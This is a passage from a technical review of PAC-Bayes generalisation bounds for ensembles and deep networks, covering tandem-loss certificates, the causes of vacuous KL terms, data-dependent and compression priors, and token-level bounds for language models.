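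Raising μ makes the bound more sensitive to estimation error. An error of 0.005 in the tandem loss changes the bound by 0.02 at μ = 0 and by 0.11 at μ = 0.29. This may be why the gains on real data were modest. The version that estimates the tandem loss and the average member loss separately gave guarantees close to those of the plain tandem bound for random forests, and usually tighter ones for ensembles of five different kinds of classifier. Another version estimates the shifted tandem loss directly, using its variance. It often chose weights with a lower test error but gave looser guarantees.

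### Certificates for deep ensembles

Hauptvogel and Igel applied the tandem bound to neural networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained ResNet20, ResNet110 and WideResNet28-10 on the CIFAR image datasets, a recurrent network on IMDB film reviews, and ResNet50 on EyePACS, a set of retina photographs for detecting diabetic eye disease. They used half of the test set to choose the voting weights and compute the bound, and measured accuracy on the other half. Then they swapped the halves and averaged the results. They set δ = 0.05 and repeated each experiment with five ensembles.

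This design gives a valid certificate because the networks were not trained on the data used to compute the bound. Hauptvogel and Igel contrast it with joint training on Masegosa's log-loss objective, which they believe loses the guarantee. They are right if the prior covers only the trained networks. If the prior covers all possible weights, the log-loss bound still cannot serve as a certificate.

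The table shows the accuracy that the bound guarantees and the measured accuracy. The ensembles include five or six checkpoints (saved versions of a network) from each training run, but the average for each method in the last two columns uses optimised weights.

| Network and dataset | Guarantee, uniform weights | Guarantee, optimised weights | Vote | Averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
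| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.425 | 0.743 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.794 | 0.833 | 0.966 | 0.967 |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.791 | 0.793 |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.172 | 0.277 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Recurrent network, IMDB | 0.576 | 0.594 | 0.874 | 0.873 |
| ResNet50, EyePACS | 0.686 | 0.695 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

The vote and the averaged probabilities are almost equally accurate, so certifying only the vote loses little here. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed accuracy of 0.127 is well above the 0.01 of random guessing. On EyePACS, the guaranteed 0.695 is lower than the accuracy of always answering "no", because 80.8% of the test images show no sight-threatening disease.

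Optimising the weights raised the ResNet20 guarantee by 31.8 percentage points, but this gain overstates the value of optimisation for an ordinary deep ensemble, because uniform weights over all checkpoints include early, inaccurate ones, and the optimisation mostly corrects for them. In a separate experiment with a fixed training budget and no intermediate checkpoints, the ResNet20 guarantee was 0.718 with either uniform or optimised weights, and the WRN28-10 guarantee rose only from 0.832 to 0.834.

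The same is true of accuracy. With only the final network from each run, optimised and uniform weights gave accuracies within 0.1 percentage points of each other. Optimising the weights mattered when the candidates differed in quality. On IMDB, snapshot ensembles, which save a network at the end of each of several learning-rate cycles, reached an accuracy of 0.741 with the last snapshots and 0.874 with all snapshots and optimised weights. Hauptvogel and Igel conclude that one can safely include every checkpoint and use the held-out data to set the weights instead of for early stopping.

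Hauptvogel and Igel acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the optimised ensembles had extra data that the uniform ones lacked. Training each network on a resample would avoid using extra data, but it lowered ResNet20's accuracy from 0.938 to 0.928 and its guarantee from 0.743 to 0.691.

Hauptvogel and Igel also compared their ensembles with published results for Bayesian ensembles, whose members are samples from an approximate posterior. The uniform deep ensembles matched or slightly beat the Bayesian ones. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet20, accuracy was 0.938 for 24 networks and 0.936 for 27 posterior samples. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet110, it was 0.794 for 24 networks and 0.781 for 10 samples. The ensemble sizes and training set-ups often differed, so small differences mean little. However, several of the Bayesian papers reported better single networks than Hauptvogel and Igel obtained,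 which should have favoured the Bayesian ensembles. The comparison covers only accuracy, so it does not show which ensembles have the better log-likelihood.

### How much the factor of 4 costs

For ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, the certificate limits the error rate to 0.257, and the measured rate was 0.062. Part of the gap comes from estimating the tandem loss on only 5,000 examples, and the rest comes from the factor of 4.

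We can separate the two by running the bound backwards. If U is the certified error divided by 4, the best choice of a gives an observed tandem loss of

U − √( 2U( 2·KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) )/n ).

The KL term ranges from 0, when the weights are uniform, to ln 120, when all the weight is on one of the 24 × 5 = 120 checkpoints. The table gives the resulting ranges. With unlimited held-out data, the certificate would approach four times the tandem loss.

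| Network and dataset | Certified error | Measured error | 4 × tandem loss | Share of gap from the factor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.257 | 0.062 | 0.172–0.200 | 56–71% |
| WRN28-10, CIFAR-10 | 0.167 | 0.034 | 0.099–0.121 | 49–65% |
| ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.209 | 0.717–0.768 | 76–84% |

The factor of 4 therefore accounts for roughly half to five sixths of the gap, and more data would not remove that part. For ResNet20, even unlimited held-out data would raise the guaranteed accuracy only from 0.743 to about 0.80–0.83.

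For these networks, the first-order bound might give a better certificate. The best single WRN28-10 had an error rate of 0.039 on CIFAR-10. If the weighted average of the members' error rates were 0.045, the first-order certificate would be about 0.12, compared with 0.167 from the tandem bound. The implied tandem loss of 0.025–0.030 is more than half of 0.045, so the members' errors overlap too much for the second-order limit to be lower than the first-order one. A held-out bound on the finished vote would avoid the first-order bound's factor of 2 and the tandem bound's factor of 4.

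### Bounds without a fixed factor

Leblanc and Germain reduce the factor of 2 by using the actual weights. With five equally weighted members, the vote errs only if at least three of them do, so the mean wrong weight w₁ when the vote errs is at least 0.6, and the factor falls to 1/0.6, or 1.67. For unequal weights, finding the smallest possible wrong weight means splitting the weights into two groups as evenly as possible. This problem is computationally hard, but existing software can solve it for the sizes they used. The improvement shrinks when there are many similar weights, because some split then comes close to half the total weight.

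Their method also allows ρ to be a distribution over whole sets of voting weights, such as a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative weights that add up to one. The table gives their results for random forests of 200 trees on MNIST.

| Bound | Certified error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | 26.9% | 8.0% |
| Second-order (tandem) | 44.7% | 4.4% |
| Their bound, weights over single trees | 23.6% | 22.6% |
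| Their bound, Dirichlet weights | 31.3% | 4.3% |

The vote with the lowest certificate is five times less accurate than the tandem vote. Leblanc and Germain tighten their bound after training by making the weights less even, which can leave most of the forest unused. Choosing a model by its certificate can therefore give a much less accurate one.

Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote*, avoid the factor altogether by applying PAC-Bayes to the vote's own error. They learn a Dirichlet distribution Q over voting weights, starting from a fixed distribution P, and draw one set of weights ρ from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw,

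kl( L̂(vote) | L(vote) ) ≤ ( ln( Q(ρ)/P(ρ) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

As in the earlier bound for a single drawn member, the logarithm of a density ratio replaces the KL term, so the guarantee covers one fixed vote. In 2021 Zantedeschi and colleagues obtained a similar bound for a vote that redraws its weights for every prediction. On all the datasets Bastian and colleagues tried, both approaches gave substantially tighter certificates than the first-order, second-order and binomial bounds, with comparable test errors. The binomial bound is twice a bound on the error of a vote among N randomly drawn members. Fixing the weights gave only slightly looser certificates than redrawing them.

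When the voters are trained, Bastian and colleagues split the data into halves, train a set of voters on each half and evaluate it on the other. The certificate then bounds a weighted average of the two votes' error rates, not the error rate of either vote. Their voters were decision stumps, which split on a single feature, and trees from random forests, so the size of the improvement for deep ensembles remains untested.

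## Why the bounds are loose for deep networks

The certificates for weighted votes were usable because the prior covered only 120 networks, already trained on data separate from the data used to compute the bound. Otherwise, a bound on a deep ensemble's log loss needs a prior over all possible weight settings, and the bound is then far above the loss of uniform guessing. Several terms contribute to this excess, and one of them alone would make the bound useless.

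### The KL term for ResNet20

ResNet20, the smallest image network in Hauptvogel and Igel's experiments, has about 270,000 weights. Suppose each weight takes 32 bits and the prior gives every setting of the weights the same probability, which is the simplest case of Masegosa's finite-precision prior. There are 2^8,640,000 settings, so the KL term for any one network is 8,640,000 · ln 2, or about 5.99 million nats. With c = 1 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound adds 119.8 nats per example to the training loss, while uniform guessing among the ten labels has a loss of 2.3 nats.

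Bringing the KL term below 2.3 nats per example would take 2.6 million training images or a code that used less than 0.62 bits per weight. Even with one-bit weights, the term would be 3.7 nats.

The usual, cheaper alternative is a normal prior and a posterior that adds normal noise to each trained weight. Vashishtha (2026), in *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes*, measured how much noise six networks could tolerate on MNIST before their accuracy fell by more than three percentage points. For the five networks with hidden layers, the answer was a standard deviation of 0.048. With a standard normal prior, noise of this size costs

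½( 0.048² − 1 − ln 0.048² ) = 2.54 nats

per weight, or 3.7 bits instead of 32. If ResNet20 tolerated the same noise, its KL term would be 13.7 nats per example, which is still six times the loss of uniform guessing.

Vashishtha's bounds on the error rate with this prior ranged from 45% for a linear classifier with 7,850 weights to 947% for a convolutional network with 4.2 million. The five larger networks all tolerated the same amount of noise, so the bounds grew among them almost entirely because of the number of weights.

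### The cost of a mixture of networks

When each of the E networks has weight 1/E, the KL divergence in Masegosa's theorem is the average of ln(1/π(θ)) over the members, minus ln E. Since ln(1/π(θ)) is the length in nats of the best code for θ under the prior, the KL divergence is roughly the code length of one typical member. For five networks and 50,000 examples, subtracting ln E reduces it by 0.00003 nats per example. A reduction of one nat per example would take e to the power 50,000 networks.

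The same holds approximately for noisy networks. If ρ is an equal mixture of E distributions ρ_j, then

KL(ρ‖π) = (1/E) Σ_j KL(ρ_j‖π) − (1/E) Σ_j KL(ρ_j‖ρ),

and the last term lies between 0 and ln E. It is zero if all the ρ_j are identical and close to ln E if they hardly overlap.

The mixture adds little to the KL term because the theorem bounds the loss of a member drawn at random, which requires describing only one member. Jensen's inequality then extends the bound to the ensemble. The first-order bound is therefore about as loose for an ensemble of ResNet20s as for a single one, and making the ensemble larger or more diverse hardly changes the bound's KL term. Encoding all five networks together would take 599 nats per example, and PAC^m incurs a penalty of this kind when it averages several draws inside the logarithm.

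### The other terms

The table compares the KL term with the other sources of slack, assuming n = 50,000 and c = 1 unless stated otherwise below.

| Source | Case | Nats per example |
|---|---|---|
| KL term | 32-bit weights, uniform prior | 119.8 |
| KL term | Normal prior, noise of 0.048 | 13.7 |
| Moment term | Same uniform prior, loss capped at 6.9 | at least 3.6 |
| Moment term | Same uniform prior, no cap | at least 897 |
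| Jensen step | Image classifiers | 0.09 to 0.71 |
| Hoeffding's constant | Capped loss, KL divergence of 1,000 | 0.55 |
| Confidence term | δ = 0.05 | 0.00006 |

The moment term is unknown in general, but for log loss at λ = n one can find a lower limit. In that case e^(−nL̂(θ)) is the product of the probabilities that θ gives to the n true labels. Because the examples are independent, one member's contribution to ψ/n is exactly

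L(θ) + ln E[ p(y | x, θ) ],

where the mean is over new examples. A network that gives every label a probability of 0.1 contributes nothing. Now take a network that always predicts "cat" with the highest probability that the cap allows, 0.991, and gives each other label 0.001. On ten equally common classes its population loss is 6.22 and its mean probability for the true label is 0.1, so it contributes 6.22 − 2.30 = 3.92 nats.

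Such networks can make ψ large even if they are rare under the prior, because ψ is the logarithm of a mean of exponentials. Giving them prior weight w lowers their contribution to ψ/n by only ln(1/w)/n. ResNet20's output layer has 650 weights and offsets. Setting one offset to a large number and the other 649 values to zero produces the "cat" network, whatever the earlier layers do. These settings have a prior weight of 2 to the power −20,800, which lowers the contribution by 0.29 nats and leaves 3.6. The moment term alone therefore makes the bound vacuous at c = 1.

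Without the cap, an offset of 1,000 gives a loss of 1,000 nats whenever the image is not a cat, and the moment term is at least 897 nats. A 32-bit offset can be far larger than 1,000, so for the uncapped loss the moment term under this prior is much larger than the KL term. A narrower prior would help by making extreme offsets rarer, but their probability would have to be e to the power of minus tens of thousands.

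Changing λ does not make the bound non-vacuous either. For the capped loss, the best λ in the bound that uses Hoeffding's lemma is about 4.5n. The two penalties then add up to 53 nats, about eight times the largest loss the capped predictor can have.

The Jensen gap is much smaller. It was 0.71 nats for the 16 vision transformers of Sommer and colleagues, and about 0.09 nats for the CIFAR-10 ensemble of Zamyatin and colleagues if their single ResNet 18 was typical of the ensemble's members. The diversity term recovers at most 0.125 nats of this gap, so it cannot turn a useless bound into a useful one for a network of this size.

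Worst-case constants matter once the KL divergence is small. With a divergence of 1,000 and a training loss near zero, the penalty for the capped loss is 0.69 nats with Hoeffding's lemma but 0.14 with the kl form. The factor of 4 in the bounds for votes has a similar effect.

### Training the members on the bound's own data

Hauptvogel and Igel object that joint training loses the guarantee. They are right when the prior covers only the trained networks, and the formula can then be wrong by a wide margin.

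Suppose the prior is uniform over five trained networks that fit all 50,000 of their training images perfectly. With equal voting weights, the KL divergence and the empirical tandem loss are both zero, and the tandem bound becomes

8 ln(2√n/δ)/n = 0.0015.

If the prior depends on the training images, which the proof forbids, the bound would limit the ensemble vote's error rate to 0.15%. Networks that had memorised random labels would get the same figure, although they would be wrong on 90% of new images.

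A prior over all finite-precision weight settings does not depend on the images, so the theorem holds for every ρ at once. It therefore covers the trained networks however one found them, even by minimising the bound. However, the resulting upper bound on the vote's error rate is about 1,900, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A useful certificate needs a prior that favours networks likely to perform well but is chosen without the data used in the bound.

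### Limits on the formula

A sharper version of the theorem might seem to be another way out. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, investigated how much any such improvement could achieve. They studied the general theorem for losses between 0 and 1, in which a convex function compares the average empirical loss with the average population loss. The kl and Catoni bounds are special cases. For a fixed dataset, they proved that no choice of function gives a value below the largest p that satisfies

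kl( E_ρ[L̂] | p ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) )/n.

This limit is the kl bound without its ln(2√n) term. Catoni's bound reaches it if the parameter is chosen after seeing the data, but that isn't valid without a grid of parameter values. When the function that defines the bound must be chosen beforehand, the limit still applies on average over datasets. Whether some function always attains it is open, though a learned function came close in some numerical tests.

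The limit sets a maximum KL divergence for any error rate we want to certify. With 50,000 examples and no training errors, certifying an error rate of 10% requires a KL divergence below about 5,270 nats, which for ResNet20 is 0.02 nats per weight. Under the uniform prior the divergence is more than a thousand times larger, so no function in this family could certify that error rate.

For small samples, by contrast, the form of the bound matters a good deal. With 30 examples, an average empirical loss of 0.02, a KL divergence of 1 and δ = 0.1, the kl bound is 0.23 and the limit is 0.16. The difference comes from the ln(2√n) term. With 50,000 examples, this term adds only about 0.0001 to the right-hand side.

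Foong and colleagues also compared PAC-Bayes bounds with held-out bounds on 30 to 60 examples, where setting data aside noticeably harms the predictor. They used artificial one-input classification problems and trained both the prior and the form of the bound to give the lowest guarantee on that family of problems. Even so, the PAC-Bayes bounds were only competitive with the Chernoff held-out bound, and the exact binomial held-out bound was tighter. The proof technique explains part of this result. If ρ equals π, the limit above is the Chernoff bound, which is looser than the binomial bound when the predictor makes errors. For one error on 30 held-out examples at δ = 0.1, the Chernoff bound on the error rate is 0.153 and the binomial bound is 0.124. Foong and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes needs a new proof technique to compete on small samples.

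### Learnable problems without a useful bound

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, showed that the KL term can be unavoidably large even for a very easy problem. The inputs are whole numbers from 1 to N, and the true rule assigns −1 to every number up to some threshold and +1 to every larger number. Fewer than 50 examples are enough for any learner that picks a threshold consistent with them to reach an error rate below 1/4 with 99% confidence, however large N is.

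A learner that puts the threshold at the largest example with label −1 has an error rate of about 2% when it is trained on 50 uniformly drawn examples and the true threshold is in the middle. The threshold it chooses could be any of roughly N/50 numbers, so the prior has to spread its weight over all of them. For N = 2⁶⁴, the KL divergence averages at least 41 nats, whatever the prior. The kl bound at δ = 0.05 is then about 0.61, which is worse than random guessing, and it approaches 1 as N grows.

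Rounding solves the problem in this example. A learner that chooses among 100 evenly spaced thresholds has a KL divergence of at most ln 100 = 4.6, and if its choice fits the sample, the bound is 0.19. But if all the inputs fell between two neighbouring grid points, with the true threshold among them, this learner could do no better than chance. Livni and Moran prove that every learner has a similar weakness. For any learner and any number K, there is a distribution that some threshold rule labels perfectly, but on which, for every prior, there is a probability of at least 1/16 that either KL(ρ‖π) exceeds K or the error rate exceeds 1/4. This is true even if the prior depends on the distribution, though it may not depend on the sample.

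The distribution depends on the learner, because any fixed distribution of inputs allows a suitable grid. Livni and Moran construct it using Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. This gives them a large set of inputs on which the learner's predictions depend almost entirely on the order of the examples. A successful learner's prediction must jump from −1 to +1 at some example, and moving that example moves the jump. The possible posteriors are therefore too numerous and too different for any single prior to be close to most of them.

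According to the meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* on the NeurIPS site (2020), reviewers objected that the paper had not used the tightest available bound. Livni and Moran replied that Seeger's bound can fail too. This follows from their theorem, since every bound in the family Foong and colleagues studied approaches 1 as the KL divergence grows at a fixed sample size.

A more serious limitation is that, with only two examples, the theorem's lower limit on the KL divergence is vacuous until N exceeds roughly exp(exp(2.6 × 10¹¹)). The result rules out a general PAC-Bayes explanation of why thresholds are learnable, but it does not imply that the KL term must be large for any real dataset.

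*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) considers limits on bounds that may depend on the learning algorithm, and uses parity functions as one example. A parity function adds up a chosen subset of the input's binary digits and outputs whether the sum is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a learner knows that the true function is one of 2^1,000 parity functions, the linear combinations of 1,000 basic ones. A sample of 1,010 random examples identifies the true function with probability 99.9%, and the learner then makes no errors. With a uniform prior over the family, the KL divergence is 693 nats and the kl bound is 0.50, the same as random guessing. No other prior gives a tighter bound on average over the possible true functions.

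The same difficulty can arise for learners that memorise noise, as deep networks can. Uniform convergence bounds the difference between empirical and population loss for all relevant predictors at once. Wang and Yang cite Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) as evidence that such worst-case analyses may be unable to explain generalisation in deep learning. A linear classifier can illustrate the problem. Each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.2 times the label (+1 or −1), and a million coordinates of random noise whose squares add up to about 32. The learner multiplies each of 100 training inputs by its label and uses the sum as its weights.

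On a new input, the useful coordinate contributes 4 towards the correct label, while the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the classifier is almost always right. Reversing the sign of the noise in every training input gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, but the memorised noise now contributes 32 towards the wrong label, so the same classifier gets all 100 examples wrong.

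This makes any PAC-Bayes guarantee for the classifier useless. The kl bound limits differences in both directions, and with probability at least 1 − δ it holds for the reversed sample. An empirical error of 1 and a population error below 0.001 are compatible with it only if

KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ≥ n ln 1,000.

Substituting this into the bound for the original sample gives an upper bound on the error rate of at least 0.999, whatever the prior. A posterior that ignored the noise coordinates could have a small KL term, but this learner does not produce such a posterior. Extending the argument to interpolating deep networks would require showing that they memorise in the same way.

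### Replacing the parameter count

Three papers from 2026 propose replacing the number of weights with a smaller measure of complexity. Two report numbers for trained networks, but neither set is a valid certificate.

Vashishtha places the prior on the data instead of the weights. The prior is a Dirichlet process, a probability distribution over distributions, here over possible datasets of labelled images. Updating it on the n training examples gives a second Dirichlet process. Training a network on a dataset drawn from each process gives a prior and a posterior over networks. Processing two random quantities in the same way can't increase the KL divergence between them, so the divergence between the prior and posterior over networks is at most the divergence between the two data distributions. That divergence doesn't depend on the number of weights. On MNIST, Vashishtha reports "certified"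 error rates of 8.8% to 16.1% for the six networks. The network with 4.2 million weights had a certified rate of 8.8% and a test error of 0.8%.

Vashishtha's proof needs an upper bound on the divergence between the data distributions, but his calculation gives only a lower bound. He divides the data space into 256 cells and compares only their total probabilities, which cannot increase the divergence. The exact divergence is infinite for any continuous starting distribution, including the uniform one he uses. This is because a random data distribution gives zero probability to any particular image under the prior, but positive probability to every training image under the posterior.

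The reported figures suggest the same mistake, since each equals the network's training error plus 8.70 percentage points. The cells divide the input features and ignore the labels, so the penalty would be the same for a network that had memorised random labels. That network would receive a "certified" error rate of 8.7% but misclassify 90% of new images.

Wang and Yang replace half the parameter count with a smaller coefficient from singular learning theory. For fully connected ReLU networks, they assume that a smaller network of the same kind generated the data, apart from noise. The coefficient is then at most half the number of parameters in the smallest such network. If that network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters and the coefficient is at most 30.5. The same limit applies when the fitted network has 1,000 hidden units, although half its parameter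 count is about 6,000.

The resulting bound is still weak at realistic sample sizes. With 50,000 examples, outputs between −1 and 1 and a noise variance of 1, the best choice of λ limits the expected squared error, beyond the noise, to 0.96 plus a further term. Always predicting zero gives an error of at most 1 on the same measure. The further term comes from a constant that does not depend on n but may depend on the network's size. In the paper's matrix completion example, a simpler model with H(d₁ + d₂) parameters, the estimate of this constant grows like H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, so the bound can still grow with the number of parameters.

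Wang and Yang's main text gives no values for trained networks. The assumption that some network in the class is exactly right also excludes the misspecified case, where averaging can help most.

Maurer and colleagues obtain the most believable numbers, from the area under the curve of mean training loss as λ rises. They build on work by Harel and colleagues (2026), who consider training algorithms that start at the prior and gradually approach the Gibbs posterior. By the second law of thermodynamics for random processes, the divergence from that posterior never increases. In its basic form, their argument limits the KL divergence at any point in training to λ times the prior's mean training loss. This limit hardly depends on the data. For λ = 64,000, 8,000 examples and a mean loss of 0.5, it gives 4 nats per example, or an error rate of at most 98%, for both real and random labels.

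The area can be much smaller. In one MNIST experiment, the mean training error fell from 0.5 to 0.17 by λ = 500 and to 0.1 by λ = 1,000.

The samplers that approximate the Gibbs posterior move through the weights in small random steps. Maurer and colleagues estimate that the known guarantees would need a step size of about 10⁻⁷, which is too small to use. They instead calibrate the bound by training the network on random labels as well, where the true error rate with two classes is 1/2. They find the smallest factor on the random-label area that keeps the bound at or above 1/2, and apply the same factor to the area for the real labels. The factor was 0.77 for MNIST and 0.89 for CIFAR-10, so the calibration lowers the penalty. It assumes that the sampler's errors affect both areas in the same proportion, which they support only with a proof sketch for a simple linear model.

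The table compares their results on the full ten-class MNIST dataset with the best certificates that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained in 2021 for the same two architectures with a prior that did not depend on the data.

| Network | Method | Test error | Bound | Valid certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Maurer and colleagues | 3.4% | 24.7% | No |
| Fully connected | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 9.2% | 31.6% | Yes |
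| Convolutional | Maurer and colleagues | 1.8% | 20.3% | No |
| Convolutional | Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | 5.1% | 21.7% | Yes |

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues obtained valid bounds below 100% by training networks specifically to keep the bound low, but the test error was nearly three times as high. Their method with the lowest test error on the convolutional network, 1.5%, had an error bound of 36.5%. A bound of 20% at almost no training error corresponds to a KL divergence of about 0.2 nats per example, compared with an estimated 13.7 for ResNet20 with noisy weights. These error rates are for randomly drawn networks on an easy dataset, and none of them bounds the log loss of an ensemble.

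## Data-dependent priors, compression and held-out data

Researchers have built priors that favour good networks without using the data used to compute the bound. They base these priors on a network's random initial weights, a separate part of the data or the length of the network's description.

### Priors centred on the random starting weights

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained the first error bounds below 100% for networks with many more weights than training examples. They used a two-class version of MNIST (digits 0–4 against 5–9) with 55,000 training images. After ordinary training, they placed a normal distribution around the trained weights, with a separate width for each weight, and adjusted the centres and widths by gradient descent to minimise the bound. Their prior is a normal distribution centred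 on the random initial weights, with one width shared by all weights.

If training moves a weight from w₀ to w, the posterior width is s and the prior width is r, the weight costs

½( s²/r² − 1 − ln(s²/r²) + (w − w₀)²/r² )

nats. In the earlier estimate for ResNet20, the prior had width 1, and noise of 0.048 cost 2.54 nats per weight. With a prior width of 0.05, the same noise costs 0.0016 nats, and the rest of the cost comes from how far the weight has moved. A move of 0.01 adds 0.02 nats. Dziugaite and Roy chose the prior width from a fine grid that they had fixed in advance, which adds little to the bound.

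| Network | Weights | KL divergence | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two hidden layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One layer of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | 135% |

The first network's KL divergence is about 0.011 nats per weight. The third network has five times as many weights, but its KL divergence is only two thirds larger. The bound is vacuous for random labels, as it should be. Even so, held-out data would have given bounds of about 3% for the networks trained on true labels.

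The test errors and bounds apply to a network that draws new weights from ρ for every prediction. The same method would work for a deep ensemble, whose members start from different random weights. If the prior is an equal mixture of normal distributions around the members' starting points, the ensemble's KL divergence is at most the average of its members' divergences. The bound on the average member loss would then be about as tight as for one network.

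### Priors trained on part of the data

One can also train the prior on some of the data and compute the bound on the rest. The theorem still applies because the prior does not depend on the examples used in the bound. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor proposed this in 2006, and Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues applied it to deep networks in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2020). They trained a network in the ordinary way on 50% or 70% of the data and centred the prior on the resulting weights. Starting from this prior, they trained the posterior on all the data by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound.

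The table shows how this affected the bound on the error rate. The prior does not depend on data in the two rows with a random start. The KL column gives the divergence divided by the number of examples in the bound.

| Network | Centre of the prior | KL per example | Test error of the centre | Test error after training ρ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | Random start | 0.138 | 87.9% | 9.2% | 31.6% |
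| MNIST, fully connected | Trained on 50% | 0.0010 | 2.02% | 2.02% | 2.79% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Random start | 0.104 | 94.8% | 5.1% | 21.7% |
| MNIST, convolutional | Trained on 50% | 0.0001 | 1.04% | 1.04% | 1.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | Trained on 70% | 0.0003 | 14.90% | 14.75% | 16.67% |

When the prior is trained, the posterior stays very close to it. On MNIST the posterior has the same test error as the network at the centre of the prior, so nearly all the learning happened before the PAC-Bayes step. Letting the posterior learn more makes the bound worse. For a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network with a prior trained on half the data, one training objective gave a test error of 25.4% and a bound of 29.0%, while another gave a lower test error, 23.1%, but a higher bound, 37.3%.

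Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues present this as a way to use all the data both to train and to certify a network. They also used the certificate to choose settings such as the learning rate, which normally requires validation data. Strictly, choosing among many runs requires a union bound over them, but the correction is small with 30,000 examples.

They also certified the log loss. They replaced any probability below 0.00001 with that value, so that the loss cannot exceed 11.5 nats. In nats, the certified log loss is 0.090 for the convolutional MNIST network, with 0.052 measured on test data. For a 13-layer CIFAR-10 network it is 0.71, with 0.62 measured. By Jensen's inequality these bounds also hold for an ensemble that averages the probabilities over all of ρ. (The raised probabilities can add up to slightly more than one, but rescaling them costs less than 0.0001 nats.)

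These certificates are therefore valid for an ensemble's test log-likelihood. But ρ is concentrated around a single network, so the ensemble's members barely differ. On MNIST, a vote among 100 draws from the convolutional network's posterior had the same 1.04% error as a single draw.

### Short descriptions as a prior

A third kind of prior gives more weight to networks with short descriptions. A code fixed in advance turns each network into a string of bits, and the prior weight halves with each extra bit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) shows that the KL term for a single network is then at most the number of bits times ln 2, plus a small term for the length itself. If the code allows lengths of up to 2⁷² bits, this extra term is 50 nats.

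For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each kilobyte needed to describe a network adds 0.11 nats per example to the bound's complexity term. ResNet20 at 32 bits per weight takes 1,080 kilobytes, which gives the 119.8 nats per example in the previous section. A network that took five kilobytes and made no training errors would have an error bound of about 43%.

Zhou and colleagues used standard compression methods, which delete most of a trained network's weights and let the remaining ones share a few values. They added noise to the remaining weights, which lowers the KL term if the predictions tolerate the noise. This gave the first non-vacuous bound for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with an error rate of 99.9% for random guessing.

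Planning for compression during training can give much shorter descriptions. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, write the weights as θ = θ₀ + Pw, where θ₀ is a random start and P is a fixed random matrix. They train only w, which has far fewer entries than θ, and round each entry to one of a few learned values. If w has 1,000 entries and there are seven values, the description takes fewer than 3,000 bits, or about 0.04 nats per CIFAR-10 example. A shorter w gives a shorter description but fits the data less well, so they pick the length that gives the lowest bound and include that choice in the description.

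The table compares bounds on the error rate that Lotfi and colleagues collected.

| Source | Prior | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Without data | 46% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Without data | 21.7% | 90.0% | 100% | not given |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Without data | 11.6% | 58.2% | 94.6% | 93.5% |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | Trained on data | 1.5% | 16.7% | not given | not given |
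| Lotfi and colleagues | Trained on data | 1.4% | 16.6% | 44.4% | 40.9% |

When the prior doesn't depend on data, compression clearly gives the tightest bounds of these methods, but they are still far above the error rates of good networks. Even on MNIST, the best such bound is 11.6%, while a convolutional network trained conventionally by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had a test error of 0.9%. The guarantee covers one compressed network, but compression could also certify an ensemble's capped log loss, because five networks have about the same KL term as one.

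### Bounds for language models

Language models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) extended compression bounds to these models, treating each document as one independent example. The bounds were non-vacuous for models with more than 800 million parameters and improved as the models grew. The certified losses include top-1 error, which is how often the model's top-ranked token is wrong.

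*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that models compressed for document-level bounds were compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text. Heavy compression was needed because a training set contains far fewer documents than tokens, and a small n leaves room only for a very short model description. For example, if a million documents have 1,000 tokens each and the compressed model takes 10 megabytes, the KL term is 55 nats per document but 0.055 nats per token. Counting tokens instead of documents made the bounds non-vacuous for models with up to 70 billion parameters.

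Consecutive tokens are not independent, so the proof uses martingales, which are sequences whose expected next value, given the past, equals the current one. It compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the tokens before it. The bound therefore limits the expected loss on a newly sampled next token in contexts from the training text. It does not directly limit the loss on new documents, which is what most people mean by test performance.

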